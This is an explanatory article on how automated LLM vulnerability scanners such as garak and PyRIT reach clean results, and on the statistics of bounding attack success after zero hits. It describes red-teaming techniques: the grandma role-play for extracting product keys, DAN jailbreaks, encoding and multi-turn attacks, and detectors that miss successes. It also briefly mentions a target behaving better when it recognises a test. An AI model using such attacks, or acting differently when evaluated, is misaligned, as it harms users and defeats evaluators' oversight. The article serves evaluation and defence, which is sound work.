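# What a clean result from an automated model vulnerability scanner shows

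## How a model scanner produces a clean result

A model vulnerability scanner is a program that sends a language model many hostile prompts and automatically checks the replies for failures. These include jailbreaks (a prompt gets the model to break its safety rules), prompt injection (text planted in the model's input overrides the developer's instructions), leaks of private data, and toxic or false output. Well-known open-source scanners include garak, which NVIDIA maintains; PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team; Giskard; and promptfoo. The system under test, or target, can be a model alone or a complete application with its own filters, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

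A scan is clean when the scanner marks no replies as successful attacks, or when the number it marks stays below a preset threshold. Whether a clean result also reflects the target model's behavior depends on how the scanner classifies replies.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four scanners and finds the same basic design in each. The test suite is made of pairs, in which one component supplies attacks and the other decides whether they worked. In garak these components are the probe and the detector. A probe can replay stored prompts or have a second language model write new ones during the scan. A detector can search the reply for certain words, or it can be a language model itself, usually called a judge.

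### One attempt through garak

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their scanner, garak, on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. garak sends prompts instead of packets. One of its probes, grandma.Win10, tries to get a Windows 10 product key from the target model. The grandma probes use a role-play in which the user asks the model to act as a dead relative who used to lull them to sleep by reciting activation codes.

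A component called the harness starts the probe and looks up the probe's recommended detector. The probe then wraps its prompt in a record called an attempt and passes it to the generator, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* describes as the connector to the target. The generator sends the same prompt five times by default, because a language model's output varies between runs and a single reply would be weak evidence.

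The generator writes the five replies into the attempt, and the detector gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The main detector for grandma.Win10 is productkey.Win5x5, which, judging by its name, looks for the five groups of five characters that make up a Windows key. The evaluator then counts the hits and passes. The default evaluator, described in garak's *Scan evaluation*, treats a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit and anything lower as a pass.

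Garak reports its final result as a fraction such as 840/840, the number of replies it scored as acceptable over the total scored. At five replies per prompt, 840 replies come from only 168 prompts. The difference between counting replies and counting prompts matters when a result is called clean because its attack success rate falls below a threshold. If a jailbreak works on one reply in five, the attack success rate over all replies is 20%. A lenient threshold might pass that rate, although an attacker who keeps retrying will soon succeed. Garak therefore also prints hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a prompt succeeds, averaged over prompts. In the worked example in garak's *Reporting*, hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. When there are no hits at all, the attack success rate and hit@k are both zero.

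A default garak run uses only the probes that its developers have marked as active, and only the main detector for each. For example, the grandma probe's second detector, MitigationBypass, stays off unless the user asks for it. Probes that can scale their number of prompts aim for no more than 256 by default. Unless the user turns it off, garak also prints a caution that the run might not be very thorough. Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, because the scores have no common scale and scores from different probes cannot be compared.

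### How PyRIT, Giskard and promptfoo differ

When Brokman and colleagues tested garak in 2024, it relied mainly on stored prompts and string matching. The current release, 0.18.0, keeps many of those probes and adds others, such as tap and goat, that revise their attacks based on the target's replies. The other three tools rely more on models to write attacks and judge the replies.

*Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* describes Giskard version 3 as a rewrite from scratch, with a scan that replaces the one Brokman and colleagues tested. The user describes the application in plain language, say a support agent for a retail bank that must never give investment advice, and a language model writes attacks to fit it. Of the seven attack generators available, two replay public datasets of harmful requests, one appends a string of meaningless-looking tokens to a harmful prompt,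 and two (GOAT and Crescendo) hold a conversation that works towards the forbidden answer over several turns. A judge reads every reply. Small settings change which attacks run. If the user limits the scan to single messages, GOAT and Crescendo do not run, and a generator that replays a dataset skips any language the dataset does not contain.

PyRIT, now at version 1.2.1, organises a scan around a scenario, which combines attack techniques, a dataset of objectives, and a scorer that decides whether a reply met the objective. Of the ten scenarios in Microsoft's *Scenarios*, some send one message and others carry on a dialogue. The scenario text_adaptive picks techniques separately for each objective, usually choosing the one that has worked best so far, and stops after three. By default it draws at most four items from each of seven datasets, so a run pursues no more than 28 objectives across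 hate, violence, harassment, data leakage and three other subjects. Seven of the other nine scenarios have the same limit per dataset. Users can raise the limit, but a scan with the default settings tests only a small sample.

Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a plugin that writes a hostile input for one type of failure and a strategy that determines how to deliver it, for example in a simple encoding such as Base64 or over a multi-turn conversation. If the first attempt fails, the tool writes a follow-up based on the earlier exchange and continues until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit on attempts. The grader is a language model, gpt-5 by default.

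These differences affect what a clean result refers to. A scan with stored prompts tests the target against the same list each time, which lets users compare runs but also lets someone train a model to pass. For scans with generated attacks, Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* tells users to save the suite if they want to repeat it, since two scans of the same agent will otherwise send different attacks. The quality of these attacks depends on the model that writes them and on how well the user described the target. In multi-turn attacks, the judge's verdict also determines whether the conversation continues. Microsoft (2026) explains that in PyRIT a "True" verdict ends the attack at once. If the judge misses a success on the third turn, the conversation continues, and the scanner records the attack as a failure unless the judge detects a success later.

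### Missed successes and missed weaknesses

Suppose people have read 200 replies from a scan and decided which ones show a real failure. Their decisions are the ground truth for checking the detector's marks. The figures here are invented.

| | Detector marks a hit | Detector marks a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 15 | 5 |
| The attack failed | 9 | 171 |

The five successes in the right-hand column are false negatives. Sensitivity, which garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* calls recall, is the share of real successes that the detector marks, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that the detector leaves unmarked, here 171 out of 180, or 95%. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* uses "false positive" for a wrong verdict in either direction, so the term can also mean a missed attack there.

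In a scan with no hits, both cells of the left-hand column are zero. If any attack succeeded, it is in the top right-hand cell, and nothing in the scan results distinguishes it from the passes below. The scanner's sensitivity therefore can't be calculated from the scan. It has to be measured separately, usually on a set of replies that people have labelled. Brokman and colleagues found error rates of up to 37% in recognising successful attacks.

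False negatives are also spread unevenly over the replies. garak's detector for "DAN" ("do anything now") jailbreaks searches for markers such as "[DAN]" in the reply. If a target answers the harmful question without the marker, the detector will miss it on all five replies and on every similar prompt. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in keyword detectors generally, and compare them to virus signatures because each one catches a single known issue and does not generalise.

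All of this concerns missed successes, where the attack worked but the detector did not flag it. A scan can also miss a weakness because no probe tried the attack that works. In the product key example, if the target plays the grandmother and spells the key out in words, a detector that looks for five groups of five characters will probably pass the reply, which is a missed success. If the target refuses the grandmother prompt but would give the key to somebody who asked in another language, and no probe did so, the scan has missed a weakness. A person could still find a missed success by reading the log, but a missed weakness produces no reply to find, so it does not appear in a table like the one above, which counts only replies.

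Coverage is how much of the relevant range of attacks and failures a scan tests. It is easy to confuse with the number of probes. garak has more than 190 probes, but a probe that rewords an existing one adds little coverage. Derczynski and colleagues wrote that a fixed set of prompts has "intrinsically limited coverage" of a model's possible inputs, so they added adaptive probes.

Sensitivity can reflect either kind of miss, depending on what the tester counts. If the tester measures it on labelled replies, it describes only the detector. The tester can instead measure it against a list of known flaws in the target, as is usual for scanners of ordinary software. Flaws that the tool never exercised then count as misses too. A scanner could score 30% on this second measure even if its detector scores 95% on the first.

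### From no hits to fit to deploy

A hit is fairly easy to check because somebody can read the reply and see whether the attack worked. With a clean result there is no such reply, and a team has to rely on four things at once to conclude from "no hits" that the model is fit to deploy.

1. The attempts ran and gave replies that the detector could score.
2. The detector would have seen a success if there had been one.
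3. The attempts represent what attackers will do.
4. The target that the team scanned is the target that it deploys.

The first link can fail because scans sometimes break down. A connection can time out, a filter can return something the scanner cannot parse, or the model meant to write the attacks can refuse. garak counts outputs it cannot score separately, as "nones". Each entry in the report gives the number of passes, evaluated outputs and nones, and the total excludes the nones. With some newer probes, the report also breaks these counts down by intent, which is garak's word for a behaviour that an attack tries to bring about, such as giving out product keys. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* still described this feature as experimental in July 2026. If every output for an intent was unscoreable, the report shows 0 out of 0 for that intent, along with the number of nones and a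 null score. The scan tested nothing there, because the target never gave a usable reply. Anyone who looks only for hits will see zero, just as they would if the target had passed 500 out of 500.

Partial losses are harder to notice. If 497 of 500 outputs can't be scored (nones) and the other three pass, the entry shows 3 out of 3, a 100% pass rate. Only the number of nones gives a reason to doubt that rate.

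Other tools also record inconclusive tests separately from passes. Promptfoo separates errors, where it could not parse the output, from passes and fails. PyRIT has four outcomes for an attack: success, failure, undetermined and error. DefectDojo, a platform that collects findings from many security tools, imports PyRIT's undetermined attacks as low-severity findings for a person to read, and omits the failures because it treats them as passing tests. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes another red-teaming tool, which counts an attack as errored if the attacking model declined its role and the turns it did send achieved nothing. The tool excludes these attacks from the success rate and prints how many it excluded, but its sample report shows an errored attack with a score of 0.00. The default threshold for a breach is 0.3, so a script that read only the scores would count that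 attack as one the target had resisted.

The second link depends on the detector's sensitivity to this kind of attack on this target, which is often unknown. garak's developers have not checked all of their detectors against labelled replies, and for those without such figures, the confidence intervals in a garak report assume a perfect detector. Judges also need context. Without information about what a bank's support agent may disclose, a judge cannot identify replies that disclose too much. Giskard warns its users that a clean run "is not a certificate" and that the judge "can be wrong either way".

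The third link concerns both coverage and effort. The attackers who matter most will adapt their attacks to the target. A scan of 28 objectives with three techniques each may represent a casual attacker quite well but a determined criminal hardly at all. So the link can hold for one deployment and fail for another with the same scan report, depending on who has a reason to attack the system.

The fourth link can fail before the scan starts. Unless the user or the probe supplies something else, garak gives chat models the system prompt "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt". A team that scans a model this way has not tested its own instructions or filters, or any ability its product has to access customer records or send email. garak and Giskard can both test the complete application, so this gap comes from how people use the tools. The target can also change after the scan. Derczynski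 and colleagues point out that providers update models while they are in service, sometimes from one day to the next.

No single kind of evidence covers all four links. The scanner's own log, with its errors and nones, is enough to check most of the first link. Labelled replies test the second. Statistical theory partly addresses the third by showing how often an attack could still succeed after a given number of failures, but only for attacks of the same kind as those in the scan. Comparisons between scanners, and fresh attacks on systems that had already passed, give more direct evidence on the third link. Tests of software scanners against known flaws come from a neighbouring field and mix the second link with the third, as expected from the two meanings of sensitivity. Repeat runs with changed settings or later versions test the fourth. Incidents can reveal a failure in any link, though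 it may take an investigation to find which one. Studies of how people read scan reports show which links they check before they deploy.

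## What zero hits can prove: the statistics

Zero hits in 300 attempts can rule out only high success rates. Attacks that succeed once in a thousand attempts on average would still produce no hits in about three out of four such scans. The simplest way to calculate which rates the result rules out uses only the number of attempts. It assumes that the detector is perfect and that the attempts are independent.

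### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so there is some value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 attempts, p is about 1% (0.99% without the approximation). If the true success rate were any higher, more than 95% of such scans would contain at least one hit.

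James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Their paper restricts the rule to n above 30 because the approximation is less accurate in small samples. For ten attempts, 3/n gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

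*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public sets of attack prompts. A clean run through AdvBench's 520 prompts puts the success rate below 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often a target with a known weakness would come out clean. The table shows this for three success rates. The column for 300 attempts uses the same formula, and the other two columns are Kaur's figures.

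| True success rate | Clean after 300 attempts | Clean after 2,100 | Clean after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 81% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A clean run on a suite that size is good evidence against a weakness that shows up once in a hundred attempts, but very poor evidence against one that shows up once in ten thousand.

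The 95% describes the method, not the chance that the true rate is below 1%, which would depend on what was known before the scan. The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from the binomial distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing reinforcement-learning systems, uses this interval because the common approximations fail too often when the true rate is near zero. Some papers split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit even when there are no hits, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does. This raises the bound for 300 clean attempts to 1.2%, so two reports can give different bounds for the same scan and both be correct.

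An upper bound also makes a poor estimate. Suppose a team's old filter let through 5 attacks in 1,000 and its new one let through none in 300. If the team compares the old filter's observed rate (0.5%) with the new filter's upper bound (1%), the new filter looks worse, although it has let nothing through. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for encouraging people to mix estimates and bounds in this way, and because it overstates risk even more when people combine several bounds. If ten probes each have 300 clean attempts, adding their 1% bounds suggests that an attacker who makes one attempt of each kind could succeed as often as 10% of the time. The ten clean results together put that chance below 1%, because ten rates that were all close to 1% would almost certainly have produced at least one hit.

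### Prompts that succeed or fail together

Model scanners often break the assumption of independence, because they generate many prompts from a few ideas. If the 300 prompts come from ten jailbreak templates, each filled with 30 different requests, and each template works either for all 30 or for none, the scan has run only ten independent tests. With n = 10, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. If 26% of templates like these worked, the scan would still be clean about one time in twenty.

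Most real scans lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians describe the overlap with an intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 when prompts from one template behave as if unrelated and 1 when they all succeed or fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation

With 30 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 prompts are worth about 77 independent ones and the bound rises to 3.8%. Kaur warns that this is a shortcut, since the design effect was made for variances, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. That model gives about 2.2% with the same inputs. The shortcut's bound is too high here, but both bounds are well above 1%.

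A team can't estimate the correlation from a clean scan, because the correlation shows up as hits clustering in some templates and not in others, and a clean scan has no hits. The team has to estimate it from scans of weaker targets or assume a high value to be safe.

Several replies to one prompt also form a cluster. For the garak result of 840/840 from 168 prompts, the bound is 0.36% if the replies are independent and 1.8% if all five replies to each prompt always agree. Kaur found the same ambiguity in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five replies per prompt, but the card counts only prompts, so the rate per reply can't be calculated from it. In one of the flagged cases, the model produced harmful output in about half of its samples.

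At the extreme, a tester can send a single prompt over and over, as Nazeri and colleagues did to bound the chance that a model ever gives a harmful answer to it. The answers are easy to make independent, since each is a fresh random draw, but the bound covers only that prompt at one setting. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is) and four at 1.0.

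Nazeri and colleagues also describe a way to detect risk that ordinary sampling can miss. They steer the model towards harmful continuations, collect those they find, and add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives each one. If the classifier that labels the answers is right, the sum is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer. It can be above zero even for a prompt that produces no harmful answers in thousands of ordinary samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a scanner that works through a public interface doesn't have.

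Kaur argues that when an attack adapts, the whole campaign should count as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply. If PyRIT's adaptive scenario fails on all 28 objectives of a full default run, the upper bound on its success rate is about 10% of such objectives, however many messages it sent. Even this assumes that the objectives are independent.

### Correcting for a detector that misses successes

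The detector is the next assumption to relax. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the equation that links the attack success rate in a report to the true one:

expected measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the real successes that the detector marks, and the second is the false alarms. If a detector marks 60% of successes and never raises a false alarm, the second term is zero and the measured rate is 0.6 times the true rate. A clean scan of 300 independent attempts puts an upper bound of 1% on the measured rate, so the true rate could be as high as 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%.

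That correction is fairly mild, but with clustered prompts it can be milder or harsher, even at the same average detector sensitivity of 60%. If the detector misses 40% of successes at random, a template that worked 30 times would almost certainly still produce a hit, so the bound of 26% for ten templates hardly changes. If the detector misses every success from four templates in ten, for example because those replies never contain the marker it searches for, the bound rises to 43%.

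Solving the equation for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists have used for decades to correct surveys of disease:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen correction is named after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. If a scanner has perfect specificity, the correction divides its hit rate by its sensitivity, so a clean scan gives an estimate of zero whatever the sensitivity. The correction therefore has to be applied to the upper bound on the hit rate, which is above zero.

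If a detector's specificity is below 100%, the formula gives a negative success rate when a scan finds no hits. The detector in the previous section's invented table had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, so a measured rate of zero gives −0.05 / 0.70, or about −7%, which is impossible. An online calculator from Ausvet, a veterinary epidemiology consultancy, marks such results "<0" and treats them as inconsistent with the error rates the user entered. A model scan with no hits can show the same inconsistency. A detector with 95% specificity should raise about 15 false alarms on 300 harmless replies, and the chance of it raising none is around one in five million. If it raises none, either it makes fewer false alarms on these replies than it did on the labelled ones, or it isn't working. When calculating the bound, it is safest to assume no false alarms, since any other assumption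 makes the bound smaller.

A scan that counts as clean only because its hits stayed under a threshold needs different treatment. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about three of 300 harmless replies. If all three hits are real, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.6%, before allowing for successes the detector missed. Reading the three replies to check whether they are real successes takes a few minutes.

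The correction breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly one, because the detector is then hardly better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that intervals can widen sharply in this case. The error rates must also hold for the target being scanned. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, so the measured rates average 60% and 46%. Sensitivity figures measured on a different target may therefore give the wrong correction.

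### Why garak's interval shrinks to nothing

Garak prints a 95% confidence interval next to each attack success rate. It computes the interval by bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for everything the scan might have produced. Given 300 results, for example, garak draws 300 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the success rate. It does this 10,000 times by default, and the middle 95% of the rates forms the interval.

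This approach is reasonable when a sample contains both hits and passes. When it contains only passes, every draw is a pass and all 10,000 rates are zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

For confidence intervals, garak offers only the methods "bootstrap" and "none", and its documentation describes no exception for samples without hits. It gives no interval for fewer than 30 results. A clean scan of 30 results therefore gets the same interval as a clean scan of 3,000, and that interval is the narrowest garak gives, although the exact upper bounds on the hit rate are 9.5% and 0.1%.

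When garak has figures for a detector's sensitivity and specificity, it corrects its intervals for them. If those figures are fixed numbers, an interval computed from zero hits still has no width, because every resample gives the same rate before the correction and so the same rate after it. Rebuilding the interval with garak's tool doesn't help either, even with 50,000 resamples at 99% confidence, because every resample of zeros contains only zeros. The user can calculate a proper bound by hand from the counts in garak's report.

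*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that doesn't collapse to 0% to 0% when a scan finds no hits. The method first adds roughly two imaginary hits and two imaginary passes to the test results, and one of each to both sets of labelled replies used to measure the judge. It also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's estimated sensitivity, which matters because people rarely label many successful attacks. If a judge caught 12 of 20 labelled successes, raised no false alarms on 180 labelled failures, and then flagged none of 300 attempts, the interval would run from 0 to about 2.5%. This is a large-sample approximation and still assumes that the attempts are independent.

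### From a bound to a probability

A team deciding whether to deploy usually wants to know how likely it is that the target has a serious weakness. The rule of three can't answer that, because it takes no account of what the team believed before the scan. Bayes' theorem does. Call the earlier probability the prior, and let d be the chance that the scan would report the weakness if it were there. If the scan never reports a weakness that doesn't exist, then after a clean result:

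new probability = prior × (1 − d) / (prior × (1 − d) + 1 − prior)

Suppose a target is 50% likely to have the weakness before the scan, and the scan finds the weakness 40% of the time when it is present. Out of 100 such targets, 50 have the weakness, and 30 of those come out clean, as do all 50 sound targets. The weakness is therefore present in 30 of the 80 clean targets, or 37.5%. If the probability before the scan were 90%, the same clean result would lower it only to about 84%.

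A clean result is strong evidence that a weakness is absent only if the scan is very sensitive. To lower the probability that the weakness exists from 50% to 5%, the scan would have to find it about 95% of the time when it is present. Lowering the probability from 90% to 5% would require a detection rate above 99%. A second scan helps only if it could find what the first missed. Two independent scans that each find the weakness 40% of the time would lower the probability from 50% to about 26%, whereas replaying the same prompts against the same target adds much less.

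People disagree about which prior to use. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. In its words, "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a model scan, the information might include how similar models have fared and whether anybody has jailbroken the previous version. Two teams with different priors will rationally draw different conclusions from the same clean report.

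Kaur avoids choosing a prior by reporting the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a result should shift anyone's odds. Kaur compares a given success rate with half that rate. After 520 clean prompts, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The number of clean prompts needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur calculates that 915 are needed when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

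One of Kaur's headline findings is that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. A single hit also points towards the safer hypothesis, as Kaur acknowledges later, because a target with a 1% success rate should produce about five hits in 520 attempts. The finding therefore compares stronger and weaker evidence of safety, rather than evidence for and against it.

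Estimating d is harder. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness and counting how often it succeeds. The procedure should also fail on models without the weakness, since an attack that works on everything can't be used to distinguish safe targets from unsafe ones. In one invented example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of nine in favour of the model being acceptable, which Kaur equates with about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test set at a rate of 0.1%. If the target behaves better when it recognises a test, the control will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

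### Demonstrating freedom from disease

Veterinary epidemiologists have developed this reasoning furthest, because countries that export livestock often have to show that a disease is absent without testing every animal. Their first step is to choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the survey is meant to catch. The chance that the survey finds at least one infected animal, if the disease is present at that level, is then:

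1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)ⁿ

The same formula works with attempts in place of animals and a detector in place of the test. For a design prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 60% and 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one detection is 84%, which is the value of d to use in Bayes' theorem. A clean result then lowers a prior of 50% to about 14%, and a prior of 90% to about 60%. The scan would need 498 attempts to raise the chance of detection to 95%.

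Vets sample herds first and then animals within them, because infection is often concentrated in a few herds and testing more animals from a healthy herd reveals little about the others. For a scanner, this means adding templates before adding variants. To rule out false alarms, vets follow up each positive animal until they know whether it is infected, so the survey as a whole can be treated as having perfect specificity. Reading every hit from a model scan rules out false alarms in the same way.

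*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) extended the method to combine different kinds of surveillance and give older evidence less weight. After each period, the extended method adds the chance that the disease has arrived since the last survey. If each update to the target whose probability of a weakness fell to 14% has a 5% chance of introducing the weakness, that probability rises above 18% after one update without a new scan.

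Vets can base a design prevalence on the fact that contagious disease tends to spread, which gives them some reason to think an infection won't stay at one animal in a million for long. Weaknesses in a model don't spread among prompts, so a weakness triggered by a single strange phrasing can stay that rare for as long as the model is in use. A team scanning a model therefore has no similar basis for choosing a design prevalence.

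### Very low failure rates

The rule of three requires a great deal of testing when the acceptable rate is tiny. Safety engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, for which the usual target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could support such a claim. They also rejected multiplying together the small failure rates of several separately written programs, because nobody could test precisely enough whether the programs fail independently.

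Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an observer knows only that a system has run for a long time without failing, the observer can give it only about an even chance of doing so for as long again. For a scan, if every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then after 300 clean attempts the chance that the next 300 are also clean is 301/601, just over 50%. Stronger confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was built.

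A prompt costs much less than an hour of flight, so model testers can run more trials, but they face the same limit. Kaur supposes that a team can afford 100,000 independent attempts. For rates below about 14 in a million, even a clean result on all of them would not double the odds in favour of the safer of two hypotheses. Kaur recommends that for harms this rare, developers stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

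Marcel Böhme has worked on the same question for fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with generated inputs to make it crash. In *STADS* (2018) he treats each new behaviour of the software as a species and borrows a method from ecology. The chance that the next input shows something new is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 parts of the code have been reached only once, that chance is about 2 in 100,000. An input that triggers the first crash does something new by definition, so the figure also serves as a ceiling on the risk that the next input reveals a bug. (Capture-recapture, which estimates how many flaws remain from the overlap between tools, belongs to the same family.)

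This estimate is attractive for model scans because, unlike the rule of three, it uses information from runs that found no failures. A scanner would need some counterpart to parts of the code, perhaps categories of reply, and the estimate would depend on how finely the scanner divided them. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimators put the risk far too low for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs, and they devised new estimators to allow for this. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given bug as it runs, so its early results understate its later chance of success. Probes that revise their attacks in response to the target's replies have the same property.

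### When an attacker chooses the input

All these bounds apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate under a threat model, which specifies the attackers' goals, their means and what counts as success. A bound of 1% means that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed when the goals and attacks come from the same source as those in the test. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement (2026)* shows how to word such a result. Its tool, which turns written descriptions into engineering models, had no failures in 604 cases. The paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the tested mixture of prompts and models, and explicitly excludes arbitrary input.

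Kaur states the problem mathematically. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of prompts the target receives in use. The failures may all lie in a region that has almost no weight under Q and nearly all the weight under P. So without a further argument connecting the two distributions, a clean test on Q sets no limit on the failure rate under P, however many prompts it contains.

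Measurements suggest that the connection is weak for ordinary use. Kaur compared two public attack sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By one measure of shared vocabulary, the attack prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. Low similarity is expected here, because attack prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary questions. The attack sets should instead be compared with prompts that real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

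Even with a perfect sample of past attacks, the bound applies only to the average success rate over all prompts, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random and needs only one that works. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 of some kind gets through. A scan of 300 random prompts of that kind will be clean 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who finds the prompt that works, or reads about it on a forum, can send it every time.

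An attacker without special skill can also keep trying. A scan of 300 clean attempts can barely exclude a 1% success rate, and at that rate an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Methods such as SABER, from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict success over many attempts from a small number of measurements.

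Statistics can still bound the success rate of determined attackers if the sample consists of attackers instead of prompts. If twenty different skilled teams each attacked the target independently, starting from scratch, and all failed, that would put the success rate of similar teams below about 14%. This bound is much weaker than 1% and far more expensive to obtain, but it applies to people who choose their inputs.

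## Software scanners tested against known vulnerabilities

Software security researchers have often measured d, the chance that a scan reports a weakness that exists. They run a scanner on programs with known flaws and count how many of those flaws it reports. Most of the flaws come from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. The resulting miss rates reflect both poor coverage and poor detection.

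In three studies of tools that read code, the best single tool missed between 47% and 87% of the real flaws. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a detection.

### Static analysers on real flaws

A static analyser reads a program's code without running it. Simple ones like Flawfinder search for risky patterns, such as calls to functions that have caused problems before. Others, like CodeQL, follow data through the program to check whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation.

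In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran six C analysers, five free and one commercial, on 27 open-source programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Before scanning, they checked that the vulnerable code was still there after compilation, because a build setting can silently drop it.

A warning is often on a different line from the mistake that caused it. In one function from the XML library Libxml2, the faulty size calculation is on line 3, but the tools' warnings were on lines 6, 18 and 19, where its consequences could appear. Lipp and colleagues therefore matched warnings to whole functions. They used four increasingly strict rules, which varied in whether the tool had to mark every function the flaw affects and whether it had to name the right class of flaw.

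| What counted as a detection | Missed by the best tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one | 70% | 57% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in every one | 80% | 69% |

The commercial tool was the best single tool under all four rules. Combining tools reduces the misses, but part of the gain comes from marking more functions. Under the first rule, the best combination marks roughly 30% of functions, which is about twice as many as CodeQL and 15 percentage points more than the commercial tool. The known flaws affect only 0.4% of functions. Under that rule, a tool that marked 30% of functions at random would get credit for finding about 30% of the flaws.

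Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose seven free tools from a list of 161 and ran them on 165 Java programs, each with one known vulnerability, in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*. They counted a vulnerability as found only if a tool gave a warning of the right type in the right method (Java's term for a function) and a check by hand confirmed that the warning named the right weakness. The best tool, Horusec, found 21 vulnerabilities and missed 87%. The seven tools combined missed 117, or 71%.

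The jackson-databind library contained 38 of the 165 flaws, and no tool found any of those 38. Excluding them lowers the combined miss rate to 62%. Flaws from one project tend to resemble each other, so, like prompts from one jailbreak template, they are not independent.

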